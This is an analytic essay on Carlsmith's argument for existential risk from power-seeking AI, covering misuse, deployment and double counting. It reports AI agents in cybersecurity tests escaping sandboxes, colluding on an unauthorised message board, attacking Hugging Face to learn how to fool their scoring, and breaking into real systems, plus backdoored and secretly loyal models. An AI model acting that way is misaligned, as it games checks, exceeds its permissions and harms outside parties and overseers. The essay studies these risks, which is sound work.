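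With a small change, the case no longer satisfies the chain's premises. Suppose a government fears that an enemy will capture its leaders and force them to surrender, so it builds a military system that will keep control of its weapons and continue fighting even if the leaders tell it to stop. Years later the leaders, free and in their right minds, tell it to stop, and it ignores them. The system is behaving as its designers intended, so the Power-Seeking premise is false. Martin's analysis also excludes the case, because the system is acting against its operators' decisions.

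Carlsmith suggests that "unwanted" might be a better word than "unintended" for behavior in situations the designers didn't have in mind, such as a robot's reaction to an asteroid impact. That suggestion doesn't help with this case, because the designers had exactly this kind of order in mind and told the system to disobey it.

The reckless builder appears in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* as a teenager in a basement. The commenter was inclined to separate this case from misuse, but Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, which introduces Martin's analysis, counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse. Anyone who adds a misuse estimate that broad to Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for missed routes may count this case twice.

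Very few people need to be reckless for this to matter. If a million people could build such a system and one in 100,000 skipped the precautions, there would be ten dangerous systems. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* similarly argues that if small groups of ordinary citizens can build AI capable of disempowering humanity, some will release it for that purpose. A commenter found this very implausible, because large companies and governments will build such AI first, and the world will be full of very capable AI by the time small groups catch up. This is a good reply if the earlier systems can contain the later ones. It is weaker where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered pathogens, and it doesn't apply if a small group steals a large company's system.

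Small groups may also already be inside the large companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for cooperation from many soldiers and officials who can refuse. One of their concerns is hidden loyalties. A few people at an AI company might train a system to secretly serve them while appearing to serve its customers and obey the law. If governments and armies came to rely on it, those people could take control of both.

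The system is perfectly aligned from the plotters' point of view, so Power-Seeking is false. But the rest of the company also helped design the system and did not intend a coup. If their intentions are what count, the coup is unintended power-seeking and the six premises can cover it. Carlsmith's definition refers to what "designers" intend and gives no rule for designers who disagree, so the same coup could count as misuse or as misalignment.

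The plotters could lose control as well. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotters have to trust AI with the seizure, and they can't easily use people to control it at the same time. This seems right, because the staff who would normally monitor the system are among those most likely to expose the plot. The plotters therefore have a reason to get rid of these staff when they most need their oversight.

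In the remaining case, the AI system acts first. Carlsmith's list of ways a system might seek power includes getting people to do things for it, impersonating people and manipulating politics. His premises can therefore all be true even if humans take most of the actions. For example, a politician might give a misaligned system access to the army's computers in return for help in becoming dictator. Carlsmith's argument would cover this as an AI takeover if the system ends up in permanent control, but a study of misuse might well include it as a politician's coup, so the same catastrophe could be counted twice.

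### A narrow training task with broad effects

How much these cases matter depends on whether misuse makes misalignment more likely. The best experimental evidence comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, with no comment or warning. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

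After the training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm, and discarded incoherent ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested she consider hiring a hitman. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans. With the more advanced GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

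The control conditions matter more than the headline rate. Training on secure code had no such effect, so further training alone did not cause the misalignment. In another control, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained on this version did not become misaligned in the same way. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up on the intention behind an answer. Inserting a flaw without telling the user suggests malice, unlike providing one for a class.

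In the *Peer Review File* published by Nature, one referee found this control striking because it suggests that training strengthens whatever motives would have led a model to give such answers. Another thought the mention of teaching might have steered the model towards harmless behaviour without any inference about anyone's intentions. The control doesn't show which referee is right, but on either account, the same code had different effects in different settings.

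A further control bears directly on misuse. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime might give it further training so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The researchers compared models trained in this way with those trained on insecure code:

| Training | Complies with openly harmful requests | Gives malicious answers to innocent questions |
|---|---|---|
| To stop refusing | Yes | Not to a similar extent |
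| Insecure code, unrequested | Usually refuses | Yes, in 20% of answers for GPT-4o |

Producing a model that will help a criminal does not automatically produce one that acts against its user, or vice versa. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that any malicious retraining makes a system disobedient. Removing the safeguards produced a model that obeyed the criminal. The malicious answers came from training that rewarded the model for deceiving the person it was supposed to help.

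Later work has shown that training on data other than code can also produce the effect. Other researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained GPT-4o on the lists with the instruction removed. The lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, and the trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the lists. The effect also appears in models that have had no safety training to undo, and it tends to be stronger in larger models.

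One of the referees doubted that this would matter in practice. On a separate set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, models other than GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Companies are also more likely to have a few bad examples in their training data than to train only on bad ones. A later study supports the referee on this point, since at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. In that study, a little further training on good examples also greatly reduced the problem.

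That threshold is more reassuring about accidents than about sabotage, because a saboteur can choose all the examples and could also hide the result. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Tests without the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Plotters could use the same technique to conceal a system's loyalty to them. Such a system would also have to learn to deceive nearly everyone it worked for, and the experiments with insecure code give some reason to fear that the deception would spread to its dealings with the plotters, though none of the experiments tested this.

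The experiments also did not produce misaligned power-seeking. Praising the enslavement of humanity in one answer out of five is not the same as planning it, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. One referee pointed out that some of the answers treat human suffering as good in itself, whereas most writers on AI risk expect systems to harm people only as a means to something else. The experiments are therefore good evidence that malicious training can cause misalignment, but only weak evidence that it would cause the kind in Carlsmith's premises.

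### Whether the two risks rise and fall together

An academic computer scientist who anonymously reviewed Carlsmith's report objected that its framing neglects correlations between catastrophes caused by misuse and those caused by misalignment. The reviewer put the overall risk below 0.001%, and part of the objection was that misuse might provide warning shots. If criminals used AI to cause a disaster that most people survived, governments might impose controls that also made a misaligned takeover less likely.

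Other links make both risks worse. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and plan military campaigns, but willing to seize power if they get the chance. Even if everyone knew this, he argues, some people would use them to win an election or gain a military advantage, and rivals who refused would fall behind. People who want power badly enough to misuse AI are also likely to accept a high risk of losing control of it. Martin describes how governments might need mass surveillance to stop rogue groups from using dangerous AI, then keep it for other purposes until it supports a permanent dictatorship.

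Successful alignment can reduce the risk from misaligned AI while increasing the risk of misuse. A dictator gains most from AI that obeys him, and fewer people would risk a coup with AI systems if those systems were known to betray their owners. Misuse of obedient systems is therefore mostly a risk in futures where people can align AI, including those where Alignment Difficulty is the first false premise.

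The sign of the correlation can even depend on when someone looks. An attempted coup raises the chance of a misaligned takeover, for the reasons given in the comment on *AI-enabled coups*. But the commenter also noted that if AI systems take over a country on someone's orders and then hand it to that person, alignment seems to be working. Suppose an observer gives such systems a 50% chance of being aligned, and expects aligned ones to hand over power 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10% of the time. After a handover, the observer should be 90% confident that the systems are aligned. That confidence should be lower if a misaligned system might hand over power at first and wait for a better opportunity.

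Carlsmith left misuse out because he wanted to focus on misalignment. He separates the broad challenge of "making AI go well" from the narrower one of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Designers may have bad intentions, but he argues that good outcomes will be hard to reach if nobody can get AI to do what it is meant to do. This is a good reason to study misalignment separately, but it doesn't make the two risks independent, which matters when adding them.

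### Adding risks that overlap

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 3% from misuse alone, 4% from misalignment alone, and 2% from the two together. If misuse means harm that a person intends, an obedient system that carries out a coup belongs in the first group, the reckless teenager in the second, and the general whose system turns on him in the third. These groups do not overlap, so the total risk is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9%. It is easy to get this total wrong by leaving out the third group or counting it twice.

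| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count each group once | 3 + 4 + 2 | 9% |
| Leave out the mixed cases | 3 + 4 | 7% |
| Add the two full estimates | (3 + 2) + (4 + 2) | 11% |
| Assume independence | 5 + 6 − 0.3 | 10.7% |

Two researchers who each exclude the mixed cases will report 3% and 4%, and anyone who adds their figures will miss 2 points of risk. If each includes every mixed case, they will report 5% and 6%, and the sum will include those 2 points twice. The remedy is to subtract the overlap once:

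P(misuse or misalignment) = P(misuse) + P(misalignment) − P(both)

The last row of the table shows the effect of assuming independence. Multiplying 5% by 6% gives an overlap of only 0.3%, when the true overlap is 2%. In this example, 40% of the catastrophes that involve misuse also involve misalignment, although misalignment leads to catastrophe in only 6% of all futures. With the two full estimates fixed, a stronger positive correlation makes the total smaller, because more catastrophes appear in both. The total could range from 6%, if every misuse catastrophe also involved misalignment, to 11%, if none did.

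Real estimates are harder to combine because they tend to include only some mixed cases. Carlsmith's premises can cover the politician who helps a misaligned system but not the government whose weapons follow their original orders too well. If a misalignment estimate included half of the mixed cases and a misuse estimate included none, the sum would be 5 + 3 = 8%. Nobody could correct it to 9% without knowing which cases each researcher had in mind.

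## Cases that never clearly pass the deployment step

An AI system can affect the outside world before anyone decides to release it, for example by breaking into another company's computers during a test. Carlsmith assumes in two of his premises that somebody makes that decision. Alignment Difficulty concerns dangerous systems that look attractive to deploy, and Power-Seeking concerns systems that are already deployed. A system that gains influence that nobody chose to give it fits neither premise cleanly.

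### When a system counts as deployed

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves development or testing and moves "into a position of real-world influence". He admits that this isn't always a discrete point, because people may give a system influence gradually. OpenAI, for instance, first let a few people use its language model GPT-3 and later offered wider access through an interface it still controlled. The point is even harder to identify when a system keeps learning while it works. For simplicity, Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment, like a product launch.

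He calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system gains real-world power without anyone choosing to release it, perhaps by breaking out of its training environment. He thinks the main risk, though, is that more and more people will want to use systems that seem useful and well behaved in tests.

He gives escapes more weight in one of his comparisons. To explain why mistakes with power-seeking systems could do so much harm, he imagines an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory, which would not be a deployment. He argues that if such a virus could kill nearly everyone, its storage facility should be able to withstand a nuclear attack. He finds the safety record of high-security laboratories and nuclear plants not at all reassuring.

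Eli Lifland points out in his review that a system might get deployed even though it isn't superficially attractive to deploy, a gap Carlsmith concedes in his footnote on missed routes. For example, a system might do so badly in safety tests that no company would sell it, but escape during those tests. The first false premise would be Alignment Difficulty if every dangerous system were that unattractive, or Power-Seeking if others looked attractive but only the escaped one did serious damage.

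The objection also complicates Lifland's own proposal to frame the breakdown around reaching safety, because a world where nobody chose to deploy a dangerous system would still be unsafe if one could get out.

### Four ways to gain influence without a release

An unreleased system could gain influence in four ways, one of which is escaping from a test. The table shows which of Carlsmith's words cause problems in each case and how a small change might help.

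| Route | Words that fit badly | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|
| A system reaches the outside world during a test | "deployed", and "attractive to deploy" if nobody wanted to release it | "gains real-world influence", and "attractive to build or test" |
| A developer relies on an unreleased system for its own work | "deployed", if this means released to customers | "deployed inside or outside the developer" |
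| An unreleased system shapes its successors | "unintended", if the older system counts as a designer | "unintended by the people responsible" |
| Someone steals a system and runs it | "if deployed", if this assumes the developer's safeguards | "if deployed by anyone" |

An unreleased system can have a lot of influence inside the company that built it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists tasks that shape a developer's research or infrastructure, including generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this use is "upstream" of release because it affects which systems the company can offer later and how soon. The paper finds the law similarly ambiguous, so a company might avoid its obligations by treating a working system as research.

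Carlsmith's wording covers this case fairly well. He often writes as if "using" and "deploying" a system were much the same, and a company that lets an AI system direct its research has given it real-world influence, even if the system never leaves the laboratory because its work is there. A system that speeds up research is also attractive to use, so Alignment Difficulty can still be true.

An unreleased system could also influence the world through the models it helps to train. Suppose a misaligned system writes training data for the next model and includes examples that pass on its own aims. If the company releases the new model and it seeks power, the premises can cover the resulting catastrophe because a deployed system is seeking power, even though the older system was never released.

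The difficulty is deciding whose intentions count. In a footnote, Carlsmith considers a system A that builds a system B. If B is misaligned for reasons unrelated to A's objectives, he does not treat this as a fault in A's alignment. But if A deliberately builds B to share A's aims, and A counts as B's designer, then B is doing what its designer intended, so its power-seeking would not be misaligned. In the same way, a secretly loyal system is aligned with the plotters who trained it. Requiring the designers to be people removes this problem.

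Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model with enough computing power. A thief who does so has deployed it in the ordinary sense, and must have found it attractive. But practical PS-alignment depends on the inputs a system receives. A model might behave well only because its developer monitors it and blocks certain requests, and a thief could remove those controls. Whether the model counts as practically aligned then depends on whose deployment the premise covers. If it covers deployment by anyone, alignment is harder to achieve, because the model must also behave well for a thief. If the thief wants the model to seize power, the case is misuse.

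With clearer definitions, the chain would therefore cover most cases of internal use, influence on successors and theft. An escape from a test is harder to include, because perhaps nobody wanted to use the system outside the test.

### The Hugging Face attack

Escapes of this kind happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

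Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced earlier, more complex forms of cheating. It believes that the unauthorised communication began because agents trained to work in teams continued to do so on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

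The agents could already produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. They thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the strings, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained the strings, so the attack did not raise their scores.

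The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat and they were generally inclined to help one another. Vaid's agents similarly copied cheats from their teammates, but these agents also divided up the work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers, so they had influence both inside and outside their developer. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

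Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had also accessed other outside systems and that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. A team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

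About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Read literally, the Power-Seeking premise could count only the GPT-5.6 Sol agents as deployed systems, although both groups took part in the same attack from the same test. Even after a company deploys a model, some of the copies that do the damage may be running in a laboratory.

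METR's findings about motive need some caution. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The count of agents on the message board is more reliable because it comes mainly from a simple search of the records. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse.

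### Four incidents involving Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and later found a fourth. In each case, the instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The table combines Anthropic's September assessment with details from its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

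| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of data | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
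| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually realised that they were real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, it revised that judgement and described two kinds of misalignment. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had pursued their tasks recklessly. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer signs that its targets were real. It became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been due to chance, since that model usually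 continued when researchers repeated that part of the run.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It was assessing its own models, which is a reason for some caution, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is better but still high.

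Another case falls between an escape and a deployment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access.

### What the incidents are evidence for

These incidents show that AI systems can affect the outside world without anyone deciding to deploy them. The harm was real but far below the $1 trillion threshold in the Power-Seeking premise. If each such incident cost $100 million, it would take 10,000 of them to reach that threshold.

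The OpenAI case is the stronger example of misaligned power-seeking. Some agents collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group later, as instrumental convergence predicts. This counts as power-seeking even though the goal was only a test score, because Carlsmith's definition doesn't require an attempt to gain power to be ambitious. The Claude incidents are harder to classify. Opus 4.7 was pursuing its assigned aim with a false belief about which targets it could attack, and Carlsmith does not count a mistaken belief as a problem with a system's objectives. Its failure to check whether it had permission looks more like misalignment.

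The incidents also weaken one of Carlsmith's reasons for worrying less about failures before deployment. He writes that, other things equal, developers can control a system better during testing. But both companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Anthropic found that the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had suggested that companies might run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than released ones, but presented this as speculation because outsiders could see so little of what companies did.

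People may also fail to notice what happens in a test. Carlsmith's example of an easy correction is a laboratory that sees an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed, and Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records.

Still, people found the problems and responded. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", locked away the research model's weights, delayed training runs and began isolating its tests more strictly. Better isolation would probably have prevented the Claude incidents. Corrections like these make Carlsmith doubt that failures will grow to a trillion dollars in damage. They would be less reliable against a system that sought lasting power and carefully hid its escape. The incidents are therefore good evidence that the route exists, but they provide little evidence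 of how often it would end in catastrophe.

### Reading "deployed" more broadly

Carlsmith could reply that his argument already covers escapes. His definition of deployment refers to a system's position in the world and does not require that anyone put it there. He also calls an escape "unintentional deployment", which suggests that he counts it as deployment. On this reading, an escaped system that did enough damage by seeking power would make the Power-Seeking premise true.

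That is a fair reading of Power-Seeking, but it doesn't fit Alignment Difficulty, which covers only dangerous systems that look good enough to release. A system can escape by accident without meeting that condition. To include escapes, Alignment Difficulty would have to cover any dangerous system that somebody was willing to build or test. Such systems are easier to make than dangerous ones that look good enough to release, so the broader premise is more probable.

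The broad reading also makes practical PS-alignment harder to achieve, because the relevant inputs would include those in tests, some of which developers design to provoke bad behaviour. A system that served every customer well but attacked a stranger's servers when given an impossible test would no longer qualify.

Anyone who adopts this reading therefore has to revise both credences. Suppose it raises Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 60%. In the extra 20% of cases, the dangerous systems don't look attractive enough to release, so they can do harm only if they get out some other way. If the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 10% in those cases and still 65% in the others, the new credence in Power-Seeking is

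(0.40 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.10) / 0.60 ≈ 46.7%

With the other four credences unchanged, the product rises from 5.1% to 5.5%. Someone who raised Alignment Difficulty to 60% but left Power-Seeking at 65% would get 7.7%, because they would be assuming that systems nobody wants to release are as likely to do a trillion dollars of damage as systems people are eager to use.

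## Overlapping premises and evidence counted twice

A chain of premises can give the wrong probability even if it includes every route to catastrophe. This can happen when someone broadens Alignment Difficulty without adjusting Power-Seeking. A similar mistake can happen even when no definition changes, because several of the six premises depend on the same reasons for hope or fear, and it is easy to give such a reason its full weight each time it comes up.

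### Why overlap does no harm by itself

Premises can overlap in meaning without making the product of their probabilities wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and rain always wets the pavement. The chance that it rains and the rain wets the pavement is 30% × 100% = 30%. The second premise is redundant, but it doesn't change the result because its probability given the first is 100%.

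Correlation isn't a problem either, as long as the probabilities reflect it. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets that are all the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of taking out 100 blue sweets is 1/3. The chain rule gives the same answer, with 1/3 for the first sweet and 100% for each of the other 99. Someone who used 1/3 for every sweet would get a probability of almost zero, because they would have ignored what the first sweet's colour implies about the rest.

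Double counting means letting one piece of evidence move an estimate more than once because it appears under several headings. In a chain of premises, people do this when they use a reason to set their credence in one premise and then use it again, at full strength, for a later one. The same reason can properly affect both credences, but the later credence assumes that the earlier premise is true, and under that assumption the reason may be much weaker.

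### Reasons that appear under several premises

Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking overlap by definition. Carlsmith defines practical PS-alignment by the inputs a system will in fact receive, so any practically misaligned system that people deploy will receive an input on which it seeks power. Power-Seeking adds only that people do deploy such systems and that the damage exceeds $1 trillion. Someone who doubts that the dangerous inputs, such as the rare storm in the electrical-grid example, will ever arrive has a reason to lower the probability of Alignment Difficulty, but not to lower that of Power-Seeking as well, because a system that never receives a dangerous input is practically aligned.

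Carlsmith avoids that mistake, but he uses other reasons more than once. The table combines considerations from his explanations of the credences and from his chapter on how people might correct power-seeking systems.

| Consideration | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what systems can do or how far ahead they plan | Make practical alignment easier | Reduce the damage | Make it harder to take over on a large scale |
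| Regulation and market pressure | Make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy | Encourage people to prevent costly failures | May grow stronger after a serious failure |
| Competition and careless developers | Tempt people to deploy doubtful systems | Push cautious developers to follow | Put people who pay for safety at a disadvantage |
| Learning from failures | Tests expose problems before release | Warning shots prompt corrections | Larger failures prompt a wider response |

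These repetitions are not necessarily errors. For example, incentives have their own premise, and Carlsmith mentions them again when he explains his 65% for Power-Seeking. This is legitimate because by then he is already assuming that the incentives are strong.

His appendix contains a check on whether he made the adjustment. There he gives Alignment Difficulty 35% on the assumption that APS systems are possible, without assuming strong incentives to build them. In the main argument he assumes both and gives it 40%. He explains that without strong incentives, a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. Since he gives strong incentives 80%, the two figures imply a credence x for Alignment Difficulty when those incentives are absent:

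0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x

The solution is x = 15%. This is rough because the credences are round numbers, but it is far enough below 40% to show that Carlsmith let one premise affect his credence in the next.

### The hope that people will heed warnings

Learning from failures is harder to handle. Carlsmith's first reason for doubting Power-Seeking is that he expects a good number of warning shots, so a trillion dollars of damage would mean that people had not responded to them adequately. He doubts Disempowerment partly because the world might respond better after that damage. The hope that people will learn from failures lowers both credences, but by the second premise they have already failed to learn enough from the warning shots.

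Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world responds well to warnings. If it does, the probability of Power-Seeking is 40%, and the probability of Disempowerment given Power-Seeking is 10%. If it responds badly, these probabilities are 90% and 70%. Out of 1,000 futures in which the first three premises hold, the numbers are as follows.

| | World responds well | World responds badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
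| At the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Power-Seeking is true | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Disempowerment is also true | 20 | 315 | 335 |

The correct probability that both premises are true is 33.5%. Someone who estimates each premise separately might use the 50% chance of a good response for both. They would correctly give Power-Seeking the average of 40% and 90%, which is 65%, but would give Disempowerment the average of 10% and 70%, which is 40%. The product is only 26%.

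The mistake is in the 40%. The world responds well in only 200 of the 650 futures in which Power-Seeking is true, so the chance of a good response falls from 50% to about 31%. The probability of Disempowerment given Power-Seeking should therefore be 335/650, or about 52%, and 65% × 52% gives the right answer apart from rounding.

These inputs are invented, but they produce Carlsmith's own credences of 65% and 40%. If he had made this mistake and the invented numbers were right, correcting it would raise his overall estimate from 5.1% to 6.6%. But he says his 40% is conditional on the earlier premises, and he writes that in a world with that much damage "things are looking dire". We can't tell from the 40% alone whether he adjusted enough.

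One reason is that a disaster can change how people behave next, as well as being evidence of how they have behaved so far. Carlsmith suggests that a frightening enough failure could lead to global bans that would not otherwise be possible. Suppose the trillion dollars of damage leads people to respond well in a third of the worlds where they would otherwise have responded badly. Then 150 of those 450 worlds move to the other column, and the probability of Disempowerment falls from 52% to about 38%. Someone who starts with a 50% chance of a good response could therefore reach a probability of roughly 40% for Disempowerment by conditioning correctly.

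Soares doubts that such a shock would help. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics and predicts that governments still won't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He could imagine countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres after an AI disaster that killed 50 million people.

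Soares also gives a reason for a high credence in Disempowerment that doesn't depend on how people respond. He thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising this premise to reflect a stronger correlation between the two outcomes.

Two people who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy raised the issue of warning shots. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought that a lot of optimism depends on warning shots or correlates with them, and that there are many ways not to get suitable ones. He put the probability of Disempowerment at 95%, given the earlier premises. That figure makes sense for someone who thinks that, by this point, people have probably had warning shots and failed to act on them. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who put the probability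 at 64%, suggested making warning shots a separate variable.

Nanda's suggestion would make this mistake easier to notice, but simply adding "the world responds badly" as another premise would give 50% × 90% × 70% = 31.5% in the example. That leaves out the 20 futures in which the world responds well and loses control anyway. Carlsmith likewise told Soares that a good argument should turn a shared cause into a premise, but also has to cover the cases in which that cause is absent.

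### How alarming evidence can raise the estimate too far

Counting a reassuring fact twice makes the final probability too low, and counting an alarming one twice makes it too high. Suppose someone starts with 65% for Power-Seeking and 40% for Disempowerment, then hears about the attack on Hugging Face and concludes that AI systems seek power more readily than they had thought. They raise Power-Seeking to 80%. If that is all they learned, Disempowerment should stay at 40%, because it already assumes that AI systems have sought power and done enormous damage. The product then rises from 26% to 32%. If they also raise Disempowerment to 50% because AI systems seek power more readily, the product becomes 40%, which is 8 points too high.

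The attack also provided some evidence about how well people respond to warnings, because OpenAI failed to act on several early signs. That evidence can reasonably affect both credences, as long as we account for the first one's assumptions when setting the second.

Adding the probabilities of separate routes can also count the same catastrophe more than once, as can adding estimates for misuse and misalignment. The Hugging Face attack involved many agents working together, a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and an attempt to gain access that nobody had authorised, so someone writing about any of these dangers could cite it. Suppose the attack raises the estimated probability that a group of unreleased agents will escape from a test and permanently take control by one percentage point. If three researchers each add that point to their own route, the sum of the routes rises by three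 points instead of one.

The incident could still be good evidence for all three routes. For example, it might raise both the probability that escaped agents take over and the probability that obedient agents from different companies start a war by reacting to one another. Those are different futures, so both increases belong in the total. The correct method is to identify which futures the incident makes more likely and add each increase once.

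### Correlated answers among the reviewers

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong looked for signs of shared assumptions in the reviewers' credences. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs among the six premises, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a high credence tended to give the other a high credence too. If the sign of each correlation were an independent coin toss, the chance of two or fewer negative ones would be 0.4%.

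The contributor then told readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The correlations aren't independent, because they all come from the same few people. The calculation left out one reviewer and filled in several credences for Soares, who had merged some of the premises. The contributor also wondered whether they would have included the result if it had gone the other way. Extreme answers are also a problem, because in a group of about a dozen, one reviewer far from the others can have a large effect on a correlation. Thorstad, for example, gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1% and Disempowerment 0.5%, while Kokotajlo gave them 75% and 95%.

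The pattern is still plausible. As the contributor points out, people who expect sudden jumps in what AI can do will tend to think both that alignment is hard and that a takeover would be easy. People who think incentives usually overpower caution will expect companies to build risky systems and then deploy them carelessly.

But none of this shows that any reviewer counted anything twice. The two people in the table are imaginary, and each conditions perfectly on their own view of the world.

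| | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment, given Power-Seeking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Average | 55% | 50% | 41.5% |

Their answers are strongly correlated because they disagree about how the world works, but each has multiplied correctly. Conversely, everyone in a group could make the warning-shot mistake without their answers being correlated. To find out whether a particular person double counts, one would have to ask how their credence in a later premise changes when they assume the earlier one.

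The correlation does matter to anyone who combines the answers. A reader who finds the optimist and the pessimist equally credible should average their final figures, which gives 41.5%. Averaging each premise first and then multiplying gives 55% × 50% = 27.5%. This is too low because, if Power-Seeking turns out to be true, the pessimist will have made the better prediction and deserves more trust on the premises that follow.

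The contributor thinks people find this adjustment especially hard, and compares it to a trader who loses money betting against the market on a different share on each of three successive days. On the fourth day the trader should hesitate before making another such bet, even if the companies have nothing in common, because the market has been right three times. Carlsmith considered something similar in his replies to Soares. He thought the difficulty of alignment had little direct connection with how soon advanced AI would arrive or how well people would respond. The best link he could find was that the same pessimists might be right about all three.

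### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a broader objection to arguments like this. He calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" when someone lists the stages an outcome requires, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He thinks people who do this often fail to assume that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate the later ones, and overlook other ways the outcome could happen. He thinks they also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the range, so a longer list produces a smaller result.

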